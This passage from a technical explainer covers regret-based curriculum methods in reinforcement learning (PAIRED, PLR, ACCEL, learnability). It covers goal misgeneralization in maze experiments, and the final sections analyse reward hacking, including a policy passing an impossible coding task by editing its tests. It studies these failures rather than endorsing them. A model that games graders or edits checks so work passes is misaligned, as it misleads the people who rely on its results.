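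- On one outcome, the algorithm generates a random level. The policy plays it but does not learn from it. If the estimated regret is high enough, the level enters the buffer.
- On the other outcome, the algorithm takes a level from the buffer, favoring those with high estimated regret. The policy plays it and learns from it, and the algorithm updates the estimate.

The original PLR learned from the random levels too. Jiang and colleagues show what this can cost. Suppose a fraction *p* of training comes from levels that maximize regret and the rest from random ones, and that every return lies between $B^-$ and $B^+$. At an equilibrium, the policy's largest regret exceeds the smallest achievable one by at most

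$$2(B^+ - B^-)(1-p)$$

For returns between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.1 at *p* = 0.95. At *p* = 0.5 it is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1 anyway. The bound falls to zero only when the policy learns solely from high-regret levels, which led to the surprising recommendation to discard training data from other levels.

In the maze experiments, both versions of PLR overtook PAIRED well before 250 million training steps, although PAIRED had trained for 3 billion. Robust PLR also beat the original PLR across the test mazes. Its agents solved mazes by roughly following the wall on their right.

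The other experiment used a driving game in which the agent saw only screen pixels. The agent trained for 5 million steps on tracks defined by at most 12 control points, then drove on copies of 20 Formula 1 circuits, which are too intricate to define with 12 points. Robust PLR clearly outperformed the original PLR despite learning from half as much data. It also beat the best previously published agent, which had trained for more than 400 times as many steps.

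PAIRED did worse than domain randomization in the driving game. Its adversary found simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and training on these made the protagonist a poor driver even on easy tracks. The performance gap between the two agents reflected their different driving habits more than how far the protagonist fell short of the best possible driver. Giving PAIRED a replay buffer reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

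### ACCEL

Replay can only keep levels that the random generator has produced. Interesting levels become rarer as the level space grows, and more of the random levels become easy as the agent improves. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which extends robust PLR by editing levels it has already found. After the policy trains on a level from the buffer, ACCEL makes a few random changes to that level, such as adding or removing a wall. The policy then plays the edited level without learning from it, and ACCEL adds the level to the buffer if its estimated regret is high enough.

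The method assumes that similar levels have similar regret. If they do, small edits to one high-regret level can produce many others. Mazes can violate this assumption, since adding a single wall can make the goal unreachable, but the resulting level tends to get a low score and stay out of the buffer. In the maze experiments, ACCEL started with empty rooms, so all the complexity came from edits.

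The most demanding maze test used random mazes of 51 by 51 cells, much larger than any in training, and allowed more than 5,000 steps per attempt. ACCEL agents solved 53% of them and robust PLR agents 25%, while the other methods failed. A simulated two-legged robot was also tested on terrain with stumps, gaps and rough ground. When all three were extreme, ACCEL solved 12% of the levels and PLR 1%. On terrain with rough ground alone, the figures were 73% and 23%. In a further test, editing improved results in both environments, and starting from simple levels mattered more for the walking robot than in the mazes.

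### Estimating regret

The theory assumes the adversary has access to the true regret. Nobody can calculate it outside simple environments such as small mazes, so replay methods estimate it from the policy's experience.

The usual estimates rely on a value function *V*, a second network output that predicts the return from the current state onward. **Maximum Monte Carlo** (MaxMC) treats the highest return the policy has ever obtained on the level, $R_{\max}$, as the best achievable one:

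$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\big(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\big)$$

**Positive value loss** (PVL) measures how much better than predicted the policy did. The prediction error at step *t* is $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, and

$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\max\Big(\sum_{k\ge t}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k,\; 0\Big)$$

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later errors count.

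Both estimates can be badly wrong. The table gives an example with three solvable levels, where success earns 1 and failure 0, γ = λ = 1, and the predicted return is the same at every step.

| How often the policy succeeds | Predicted return | True regret | MaxMC | Average PVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

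The level with the most regret gets the lowest score. The policy has never succeeded there, so its returns give no evidence that success is possible, and both estimates score the level as if it were unsolvable. The mastered level gets a positive score only because the value function underestimates the policy's return, and its PVL is even higher than that of the level the policy fails half the time.

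In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested whether such errors matter in practice, using JaxNav, where a simulated robot navigates around obstacles with a laser range finder. They took the best policy that PLR had trained there, collected 2,500 levels spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1, and computed both scores for each level. MaxMC rose slightly with the policy's success rate and was unrelated to whether the policy solved the level only some of the time. PVL was weakly related to this, but so noisy that many mastered levels also got high scores. As a result, the policy spent much of its training on levels it could already solve. They suspect that the value function caused the problem, because returns are hard to predict when the robot sees so little of its surroundings.

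### Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues proposed replacing the regret estimates with **learnability**, defined as

$$p(1-p)$$

where *p* is the policy's success rate on the level. The factor *p* measures how often the policy experiences a success that it can learn from, and 1 − *p* measures how much it could still improve. Learnability peaks at 0.25 for levels that the policy solves half the time and is zero for levels it always or never solves. It doesn't depend on a value function, but estimating *p* takes many attempts per level.

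The Sampling For Learnability algorithm repeatedly tries the policy on a batch of random levels, 5,000 by default, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. It then trains the policy for a while on a mixture of these and new random levels before drawing another batch.

One test of robustness samples 10,000 random solvable levels, finds the small percentage on which each policy does worst, and runs the policy on those levels again. The second run prevents bad luck in the first from making a policy look worse than it is. In JaxNav with one robot, all the methods had similar success rates over the full set, but Sampling For Learnability did better than domain randomization, PLR and ACCEL on the worst levels. It also had the best worst-case results in the standard mazes.

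The experiment also tested a method that ranked solvable levels by failure rate, 1 − *p*, which is close to true regret in this setting. This method did as well as learnability, which suggests that poor regret estimates, not the regret objective, were holding the other methods back. However, it depended on an outside check for solvability, without which it filled its training with impossible levels and did poorly.

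Learnability also has weaknesses. The game is no longer zero-sum, so the argument that an equilibrium gives minimax regret doesn't apply. Both learnability and the usual regret estimates are zero on a solvable level that the policy never solves. In the T-mazes, a policy that guesses at the junction succeeds half the time, which gives these levels the highest possible learnability even though the policy can't improve on them. Switching to learnability therefore doesn't remove the stagnation that ReMiDi addresses. The original definition also requires every episode to end in success or failure. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) extends it to other rewards by using the spread of returns on a level, with less weight on levels whose average return is far from typical.

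### Better estimates and larger levels

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* returns to regret and looks for signs of mistakes within an episode. In a level without randomness, an agent could repeat the first *k* moves of an earlier attempt and then follow its current policy. The best policy does at least as well as that, so if *V* is accurate,

$$\text{Regret} \;\ge\; \max_{k}\Big(\sum_{j<k}\gamma^{j} r_j + \gamma^{k} V(s_k)\Big) - V(s_0)$$

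Suppose an agent's expected return is 0.3 at the start of a maze. It happens to find a key, which raises its expected return to 0.8 after discounting, but then it wanders off and fails. The bound still gives a regret of at least 0.5, even though the attempt failed. The new estimate, **Maximised Negative Advantage**, averages quantities like this over the episode.

A learned value function can be too optimistic, which would give impossible levels high scores. The method therefore sets the score to zero on any level the policy has never solved. As a result, it again misses levels that are solvable but still too hard for the policy.

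The estimate nevertheless made a large difference in mazes where some goals were behind a locked door. Few random mazes require the key, and PLR did extremely poorly there with MaxMC or PVL. With the new estimate, PLR was the best of the replay methods. Sampling For Learnability also did poorly, perhaps because a success rate contains no information about what happened during the episode.

The same work revived the idea of a trained level builder. Its algorithm, DEGen, builds each part of a maze only when the agent is about to see it, so the builder gets rewards throughout the episode and doesn't build areas the agent never sees. DEGen outperformed the replay methods in the mazes with keys, and its lead grew when the training mazes expanded from 13 by 13 cells to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21. Training took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL.

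### Does training reach an equilibrium?

The minimax-regret guarantees for PAIRED, robust PLR and ACCEL assume that the game has reached an equilibrium. They also assume that the adversary uses true regret and finds the worst levels in the whole level space. Jiang and colleagues state that they have no proof of convergence.

Monette and colleagues argue that PAIRED is unlikely to reach an equilibrium. The original proof treats the game as a table of payoffs in which each side can mix its strategies freely. In practice, both sides are neural networks that learn by small changes to their weights, and the theory of such games gives little assurance that this process will converge.

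Their alternative replaces the adversary's network with a list of *N* levels and a probability $y_i$ for each one. The adversary maximizes

$$\sum_i y_i\,\text{Regret}_i(\pi) + \alpha H(y), \qquad H(y) = -\sum_i y_i \log y_i$$

The entropy term *H* rewards the adversary for spreading its choices and gives it a single best response, which changes gradually as the policy changes. If the adversary learns much faster than the policy, it can stay close to that response, and Monette and colleagues prove that training then finds a nearly stationary policy, meaning that small changes to the policy's weights would barely improve its result against the best-responding adversary. They describe this as the first convergence guarantee in UED.

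The entropy term changes the objective slightly. If we ignore the small minimum probability that the proof requires for every level, the adversary's best payoff lies between the largest regret on the list and that regret plus α log *N*. With 4,000 levels and α = 0.01, the difference is at most 0.083. A smaller α brings the objective closer to minimax regret, but the proof then requires more training steps.

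A stationary policy is not necessarily a minimax-regret policy. If a policy gets the mouse to the cheese so rarely that small changes to the policy hardly affect the return, it can be nearly stationary and still have almost the worst possible regret. The theorem applies only to a fixed, finite list of levels and requires knowing the exact best return on each. It guarantees that some policy encountered during training is nearly stationary, but not that the last one is. The version used in the experiments departs further from the theorem because it uses a different learning algorithm and, in most cases, a changing list of levels.

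With exact regret, which was available in the standard mazes, that version still had much better worst-case results than any other method, including those based on learnability. In XLand-Minigrid, a harder set of grid tasks, it beat earlier methods only when it used learnability, which has no convergence guarantee. Regret seems to be a good objective when the adversary can measure it, but the proof doesn't yet cover environments where the adversary can't.

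### Designing the task as well as the level

In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) let the adversary vary the task as well as the surroundings. Their system, ATLAS, describes each task as a reward machine, a diagram of stages with rules for moving between them. For "go to a ball, then go to a red square", reaching the ball moves the machine to its second stage, and then reaching the square completes the task and earns a reward of 1. The policy receives the diagram along with its view of the grid.

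Only 2.7% of random pairs of tasks and grids were solvable. A task might need a red square, for example, when the grid had none. Domain randomization produced agents that solved almost nothing. Robust PLR and ACCEL did far better when applied to pairs instead of grids alone. Eventually, nearly all the pairs in their buffers were solvable, even though nobody checked them for solvability. ACCEL edited both the task and the grid, and disabling either kind of edit made its results much worse.

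In a further test, the experimenters generated tasks using only objects present in the grid. With this change, 83.4% of pairs were solvable, and domain randomization caught up with the regret-based methods at about 92% success on the hand-designed test problems. In this environment, estimating regret apparently helped mainly by filtering out impossible problems.

Varying the task in this way brings UED closer to robustness across tasks. The reward machines also define what counts as success, so the training reward and the true reward are the same in these experiments.

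### When a curriculum distorts beliefs

An adversary changes how often the policy encounters each situation. This is harmless if the agent can see which situation it is in, but it can teach the policy the wrong odds for facts that remain hidden until after it acts. Uncertainty about such facts is *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from chance and the agent can't resolve it before acting.

Suppose the goal in a real T-maze is on the left 90% of the time. Always turning left earns an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The minimax-regret policy, which turns each way half the time, earns an average of 0. If the designer knows that the goal is usually on the left, the curriculum produces a policy that doesn't use that knowledge.

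*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) calls this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift and proposes SAMPLR, a corrected version of robust PLR. The adversary still chooses levels with high learning potential. When the policy learns from a step, however, the algorithm replaces the actual outcome with a fictitious one. To generate it, the algorithm samples the hidden fact from its real distribution, given what the agent has observed so far. However many right-hand goals the adversary offered in the T-maze, turning left would still earn +1 in 90% of the fictitious outcomes, so the policy would learn to turn left. In experiments that included driving on icy Formula 1 tracks, SAMPLR produced more robust policies than methods without the correction.

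SAMPLR needs a simulator that can restart from any configuration. It also needs the real distribution of the hidden facts, which plain minimax regret does not require. The adversary can still freely choose the features that the agent observes, such as the shape of a track, but the probability of hidden ice has to come from data about real roads.

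## Minimax regret and policies that learn the wrong goal

The experiments with mazes, race tracks and walking robots measured competence. A mouse that always runs to the corner is competent but goes to the wrong place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues investigated whether training for minimax regret also corrects this error. The mouse has high regret in most mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, so an adversary that looks for high regret should keep offering such mazes until the mouse goes for the cheese.

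The training reward in this work is the same as the true reward, so only the goal that the policy learns can be wrong.

### Distinguishing levels

In some mazes, running to the corner earns as much reward as going for the cheese, so training on them can't correct a mouse that has learned to run to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalize this by comparing two reward functions on the same level. The true goal $R$ rewards the mouse for collecting the cheese, and the proxy goal $\tilde{R}$ rewards it the first time it enters the top left corner. Training uses only $R$, but the policy may learn to pursue $\tilde{R}$ instead.

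A level is **non-distinguishing** if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is ***C*-distinguishing** if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true return more than *C* below the best possible.

| Maze | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
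| Cheese in the corner | Non-distinguishing | The shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese |
| Cheese elsewhere, mouse can reach both | Distinguishing | The mouse can go to the corner and stay there |
| Cheese within reach, corner walled off | Distinguishing | No policy earns any proxy reward, so one that avoids the cheese is as good as any |
| Cheese walled off | Non-distinguishing | No policy earns any true reward, so none falls short |

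A distinguishing level does not penalize every policy with the wrong goal. If the cheese lies on the mouse's shortest path to the corner, the mouse collects it by accident and has zero regret.

The danger arises because distinguishing levels make up a larger share of the levels in deployment (β) than in training (α). The worst case is when α is close to 0, so training hardly ever penalizes the proxy goal, and β is close to 1, so pursuing that goal in deployment nearly always matters. When Langosco and colleagues first demonstrated goal misgeneralization, α was exactly 0.

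### A high average return permits the wrong goal

Training rarely finds the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it returns some policy whose score on the training objective is within a small ε of the best, without assuming which one. Their first theorem concerns training that maximizes average return, as domain randomization does.

**Theorem 1.** Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and α ≤ ε. Then some policy has an average training return within ε of the best, but in deployment is optimal for the proxy goal and falls more than β*C* short of the best true return.

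The proof constructs such a policy:

1. On each distinguishing level, the policy plays optimally for the proxy goal in a way that loses more than *C* of true return. The definition guarantees that this is possible. On all other levels, it plays optimally for the proxy goal in any way.
2. On non-distinguishing levels, this play is also optimal for the true goal. In training, the policy therefore loses return only on the share α of levels that are distinguishing. It can lose at most 1 on each, so its average loss is at most α, which is no more than ε.
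3. In deployment, it loses more than *C* on a share β of the levels, so its average loss is more than β*C*.

For example, suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes and in all deployment mazes. Suppose also that every maze is solvable, that reaching the cheese earns 1 without discounting, and that a mouse running to the corner always misses cheese that is elsewhere.

| Policy | Average in training | Average in deployment | Largest regret |
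|---|---|---|---|
| Always runs to the corner | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| Always finds the cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If training stops within 0.01 of the best average, it could return either policy.

As the share α of distinguishing levels in training grows, the limit on a policy's loss on those levels falls gradually. If the policy's average loss in training is at most ε, its average loss on the distinguishing levels is at most ε/α. With ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.5 when α is 2% and 0.1 when α is 10%. The same limit applies to distinguishing levels in deployment if they come from the same distribution as those in training.

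### Low regret on every level rules it out

**Theorem 2.** If a policy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its average return is within ε of the best possible under any distribution over the level space.

This proof is even shorter:

1. The policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy could play optimally on all of them. The smallest achievable largest regret is therefore 0.
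2. A policy within ε of this has a regret of at most ε on every level, and so its average regret under any distribution is at most ε.
3. Because one policy can play optimally everywhere, the best possible average return is the average of the best returns on the individual levels. Average regret is therefore exactly the distance from the best average return.

With ε = 0.01, the theorem excludes the mouse that always runs to the corner, whose largest regret is 1. The proof doesn't involve a proxy goal, so the designer does not have to guess which wrong goal the policy might learn. Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best average return under every distribution must have a regret of at most ε on every level. Anyone who wants protection against all shifts within the level space is therefore seeking minimax regret, whatever training method they use.

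The theorem nearly restates what low regret means, and the hard part is finding a policy that satisfies its premise. If the adversary finds levels that are only within δ of the worst, and the policy is within ε of the best response to them, the guarantee weakens to ε + δ. Even the original guarantee covers only expected return, so it permits a mouse that finds the cheese in 99% of its attempts at each maze and runs to the corner in the rest.

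The guarantee also weakens if the policy can't see everything about the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that ε then becomes ε + *g*, where *g* is the minimax regret minus the smallest average regret achievable in deployment. In the mixture of T-mazes and ordinary mazes described earlier, *g* is 1 if deployment contains only ordinary mazes. This exceeds the best return in those mazes, which is 0.9, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues for such cases.

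Maximin does not give even the basic protection, because a single unsolvable maze makes it rank the mouse that runs to the corner equal to any other. When the experimenters changed the adversaries to look for levels with low returns, for most values of α about 80% of the levels the adversaries stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with cheese in the corner. The mice trained this way did poorly even when the cheese was in the corner.

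### Three grid worlds

The experiments used three environments on a 13-by-13 grid, with a 25% chance of a wall in each cell. In each environment, the common training levels rarely or never penalized pursuing the proxy goal, while the rare levels usually did.

| Environment | Usual training level | Rare training level | Proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese in a random cell | Go to the corner |
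| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same cell | Cheese and dish placed independently | Go to the dish |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | Collect keys |

In Cheese on a Dish, touching either object ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to an empty dish loses its chance of getting the cheese. In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward of 1 for each chest it opens, and opening one uses up a key. Collecting every key is reasonable when keys are scarce, but when there are ten keys and only three chests, a mouse that keeps collecting keys makes long detours and opens the chests later than it should.

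The experimenters varied the share of rare levels from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison. They trained policies with domain randomization, robust PLR and ACCEL for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests. They then tested each policy on 256 rare levels.

Robust PLR and ACCEL were each tested with two measures of regret. The *sampled* estimate subtracts the policy's current average return on a level from the highest return it has obtained there. The *exact* version replaces that highest return with the highest possible return, which a program calculates from the level's layout. In Keys and Chests, this meant comparing 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. The exact version still estimates the policy's average return from samples, but it can't underestimate the highest possible return.

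ACCEL's edits could change walls or move the mouse's starting position, but they could not move the cheese or change the number of keys. So ACCEL could make many variants of a rare level it had already found, but it could not turn a common level into a rare one.

The experimenters also tested the policies on usual levels to rule out incompetence as the cause of low scores, and nearly all the policies did well there. On the rare levels, mice that missed the cheese tended to visit the corner or the dish instead. In Keys and Chests, the experimenters counted the keys the mouse was carrying, since a mouse carrying more than three has collected more than it can use.

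### How rare the informative levels can be

In both Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, domain randomization produced policies with the wrong goal when the share of distinguishing levels was below roughly 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough to avoid this. A small but positive share of distinguishing levels can therefore fail to prevent misgeneralization, as Theorem 1 suggests.

The regret-based methods usually worked at much smaller shares. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them trained mice to go for the cheese when the share was 1%, and some still did at smaller shares. ACCEL with exact regret was the most robust, avoiding misgeneralization in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Robust PLR with the sampled estimate was generally the least robust of the regret-based methods.

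The adversary's choices explain the improvement. It selected distinguishing levels more often than they occurred in the underlying distribution, in every combination except those using the sampled estimate in Keys and Chests. The proportion it selected fell as these levels became rarer in that distribution, because robust PLR can only replay levels its generator produces, and ACCEL needs at least one example to copy.

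This dependence was clearest when the experimenters changed ACCEL's edits. One version put the cheese in the corner of each edited maze unless a random draw with probability α moved it. Most variants of a rare maze therefore became usual mazes again, and this version did worse than the original ACCEL. Another version could put the cheese anywhere, and it produced mice that went for the cheese even when the original training distribution contained no distinguishing levels. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) lists the work of Abdel Sadek and colleagues among methods that amplify evidence against unintended goals. The experiments with edits show that the adversary must also be able to create such evidence if the training distribution contains none.

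Training longer was generally less effective than choosing levels by regret. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization with a share of 0.1% gradually stopped producing the wrong goal when training continued past 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1, because longer training should reduce ε by bringing the policy closer to the best average. But at smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization gave worse results than most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The regret-based runs took about twice as long on the same hardware because they also had to evaluate candidate levels, but training for 1.5 billion steps adds much more time than that.

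Another experiment limited the rare mazes to those with cheese in a small square near the corner, then tested the mice with cheese anywhere. The regret-based methods still selected the rare mazes more often, and in some cases this was enough for the mice to find cheese outside the square. Mice trained with domain randomization did poorly for every size of square. The result is encouraging because Theorem 2 doesn't cover levels that the training adversary cannot choose.

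These results do not amount to good performance on every level. The experimenters took single policies from the main runs and tested them in one maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. With better methods and larger shares of rare levels, the mice generally succeeded in more positions, but some had blind spots, meaning positions where they failed. A true minimax-regret policy would have no blind spots in a maze like this, where it can see the entire level.

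### When the adversary underestimates regret

The most important failure occurred in Keys and Chests. ACCEL did worse there than domain randomization when it used the sampled estimate of regret, even though it did well with exact regret.

Like MaxMC, the sampled estimate is too low if the policy has never come close to the best possible return. Suppose a mouse wastes so much time on keys that it has never opened more than one chest in a maze where it could open three. If it usually opens one, its estimated regret is close to 0, while its true regret is nearly 2. In a maze with ten chests, the same mouse might open two on some attempts and three on others, giving an estimated regret of about 0.5. The adversary would then prefer the second maze, although the first is the one that could correct the mouse.

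A mouse is unlikely to reveal the mistake by luck, because it rarely stumbles on several chests when there are only three. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that ACCEL did even worse than robust PLR because it was more flexible. Once the estimates favored the wrong levels, ACCEL could fill its buffer with variants of them.

Exact regret avoids this problem, but it is rarely available outside small mazes. ACCEL's good results with exact regret therefore indicate what better estimates might achieve rather than what a designer can expect today.

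### Which goal does training favor?

Theorem 1 proves that a policy with the wrong goal can achieve a nearly optimal average, but not that training will find that policy rather than an equally good one with the right goal. Which policy training finds depends on the network's *inductive bias*, its tendency to learn some rules more readily than others.

Cheese on a Dish contains a deliberate bias of this kind. The network received one grid marking the position of the cheese and six identical grids marking the position of the dish, which made the dish easier to learn about. With one grid for the dish, even domain randomization was fairly robust when rare levels made up a small share of the total. Adding grids made domain randomization much more likely to produce mice that went to the dish, but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The extra grids did not change the regret from going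 to an empty dish, so the adversary could still find levels where this happened.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied these biases more systematically. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colors in mazes, with either one goal or two in succession. They then placed each agent in mazes with pairs of objects, many of them new to the agent, and recorded which object it reached first. The choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape influenced the choices more than color, and crosses were especially influential.

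Goals learned in the first stage often persisted through the second, so an agent trained on one object and then another still tended to favor features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, such as color, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about what was new in the second object. Reversing the order of training could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably.

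This matters for UED because a curriculum also determines the order in which an agent encounters levels. A mouse that learns early to run to the corner might keep some of that preference after the adversary starts moving the cheese. Brown and Young's result does not show that it would, because the mazes in their main analysis contained only the current goal during training, so the agent lost no reward by continuing to value the old one. A mouse that runs to the corner in a distinguishing maze does lose reward.

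Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) studied the order in which a network learns goals during a single training run in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They trained an agent to find cheese that was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the top left region, passing through the cheese where possible, and only later learned to go straight to the cheese. It learned to head for the corner first even though going straight to the cheese would have worked better in most of the training levels.

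Elliott and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between regret and complexity. They measure complexity by the *local learning coefficient* λ, which is low when a large region of possible network weights gives nearly the same regret. In their idealized model of learning, leaving out smaller terms and a temperature constant, training favors the kind of policy with the smallest value of

$$n\,G + \lambda \log n$$

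where *G* is average regret and *n* is the number of episodes. A simple policy with some regret can win at first, but the regret term grows faster than the complexity term, so a more complex policy eventually takes over.

The formula suggests why α, the share of distinguishing levels, matters so much in the mouse example. In the simplified version, running to the corner has an average regret of α, and going to the cheese has none. Suppose, for illustration, that the cheese policy's λ is higher by 10. The formula then favors the cheese policy after about 117,000 episodes if α is 0.1%, after 9,100 if α is 1%, and after 90 if an adversary raises α to 50%. These figures are not predictions for real networks, and the model assumes a fixed distribution of levels, whereas an adversary keeps changing it. But they suggest that a regret-seeking curriculum could shorten the period in which the wrong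 goal has the advantage, even if it does not remove the network's bias toward that goal.

### What the guarantee assumes

The designer does not need to know the proxy goal or recognize distinguishing levels, but training must be able to include those levels once the adversary finds them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider this realistic because simulators and learned models of environments can produce a very wide range of situations. If none of the situations available before deployment are distinguishing, choosing among them cannot help. The researchers suggest that this case may require other approaches, such as an agent that detects unfamiliar situations and asks an expert what to do.

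They also assume that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing levels. This is a demanding assumption because these levels are rare, so a designer is less likely to have checked the reward function in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in rare levels and look for behavior that is safe despite that uncertainty.

Even when both assumptions hold, regret measures only how far a policy falls short of the best possible result. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that this does not separate a disappointing result from a disastrous one. They propose two other reference points. The *baseline value* is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, as if the benefits of past human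 effort had disappeared. A result is catastrophic to degree η, between 0 and 1, if

$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\varnothing}$$

where $V^{\perp}$ is the orthogonal value and $V^{\varnothing}$ the baseline value.

In one of their examples, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. Suppose the best possible agent would achieve 9. An agent with a regret of 1 would achieve 8, which is still better than having no agent, but one with a regret of 6 would achieve only 3, losing more than half of the baseline value. Whether the ε in Theorem 2 is small enough therefore depends on how much the agent could add. A mouse that does nothing gets no cheese, so any success is a gain. Where things are already going well without the agent, even a small regret could leave people worse off than not deploying it.

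### Would a more capable adversary help?

Improving an agent's capabilities without correcting its goal could make matters worse, since the agent would pursue the wrong goal more effectively. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that the protection minimax regret offers could improve as AI systems become more capable. More capable systems should also make more capable adversaries, which would be better at finding or creating the rare situations in which a policy's goal is wrong.

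The experiments partly support this argument. ACCEL usually did better than robust PLR, training with exact regret worked better than training with the sampled estimate, and edits that could move the cheese solved the problem even when the original distribution contained no useful mazes. In each case, giving the adversary more information or more freedom made the agents more robust.

Keys and Chests is the exception. The more flexible adversary did worse there when its regret estimates were poor. Skill at creating levels helps only if the adversary can also identify which levels have high regret. A more capable system might help with this, for instance by playing the level itself to show what return is possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose testing a separate policy for this purpose, similar to PAIRED's antagonist. As in PAIRED, this would not help if both policies made the same mistake.

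## What happens when the training reward is wrong

The results about mice and cheese assume that the training reward is correct, so training regret equals true regret. If the training reward is wrong, the two differ, and UED methods can reduce only training regret because they have no access to the true reward.

### What the guarantee becomes

Suppose training works perfectly and produces a policy whose training regret is at most ε on every level. Some of these may be **loophole levels**, where some behavior earns a high training reward and a low true reward. Let the exploit earn the best achievable training return, *x*, and let the best honest behavior earn *h*, which is lower. A policy that exploits with probability *q* earns at most $qx + (1-q)h$, so staying within ε of *x* requires

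$$q \ge 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{x-h}$$

With *x* = 1, *h* = 0.6 and ε = 0.01, the policy has to exploit the loophole at least 97.5% of the time. This applies to every loophole level in Θ, even if only one level in a million has a loophole. Reducing ε, which normally means better training, makes the exploitation more reliable.

The success theorem of Dennis and colleagues changes meaning in the same way. Under its conditions, a minimax-regret policy succeeds wherever success is possible. If a program grades the work, "success" means passing the grader, so the theorem guarantees a policy that passes wherever any behavior can pass, whether or not the work is good.

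This matters most for tasks that nobody can do honestly. Suppose a coding task is impossible, but the policy could pass by editing the tests. Under a correct reward, a regret-seeking adversary does not choose such tasks. If the grader accepts the edited tests, an honest policy has the largest possible regret on these tasks, and the adversary can end up choosing them most often.

### A loophole in one level out of a hundred

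Suppose 99% of levels are clean and 1% have a loophole. Doing the task as intended earns 0.9 on clean levels and 0.6 on loophole levels, under both the training reward and the true reward. The exploit works only on loophole levels, where it earns a training reward of 1.0 and a true reward of 0. No other behavior does better under either reward.

| Policy | Reward | Clean levels | Loophole levels | Average | Largest regret |
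|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | Training | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.897 | 0.4 |
| Exploits when it can | Training | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.901 | 0 |
| Always honest | True | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.897 | 0 |
| Exploits when it can | True | 0.9 | 0 | 0.891 | 0.6 |

Under domain randomization, exploiting the error in the reward raises the average training return by only 0.004. Training often stops with an average return more than 0.004 below the best possible, so the policy may well stay honest. That would be luck, because the exploiting policy still has the higher average.

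An adversary that maximizes training regret removes this luck. The honest policy has no regret on clean levels and a regret of 0.4 on loophole levels, so the adversary offers only loophole levels. Exploiting the loophole then raises the average reward by 0.4, a hundred times as much as with random levels. In the simplified learning model of Elliott and colleagues, if the exploiting policy's complexity λ is 10 higher than the honest policy's, it overtakes the honest policy after about 25,000 episodes with random levels and about 120 with the adversary's. These numbers are illustrative, but the adversary clearly makes the exploiting policy win sooner.

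The same amplification stopped the mice in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments from running to the corner. However, a policy that passes up an exploit and one that pursues the wrong goal both miss available reward, so training regret doesn't distinguish between them, and the adversary trains away both behaviors.

How much true reward the exploiting policy loses depends on how many levels in deployment have loopholes. Its average true reward is only 0.006 below the honest policy's if 1% of levels still have them, but 0.3 below if half do.

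So far, the policy could see which levels had a loophole. Suppose instead that it can find out only by trying the exploit, and that a failed attempt earns 0 under both rewards. Trying is a bad choice on average, because it forfeits 0.9 on 99% of levels. But a policy that tries with probability *p* has a training regret of 0.9*p* on clean levels and 0.4(1 − *p*) on loophole levels, and the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. The minimax-regret policy therefore tries the exploit about 31% of the time, however rare loopholes are. With loopholes on 1% of levels, its true average falls from 0.897 to about 0.62.

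### When a wrong reward is close enough

Not every error in the reward is this harmful. Write $\hat V$ for training return and *V* for true return, and suppose they differ by at most δ for every policy on every level. Then on every level,

$$\text{true regret} \;\le\; \text{training regret} + 2\delta$$

The proof takes three steps:

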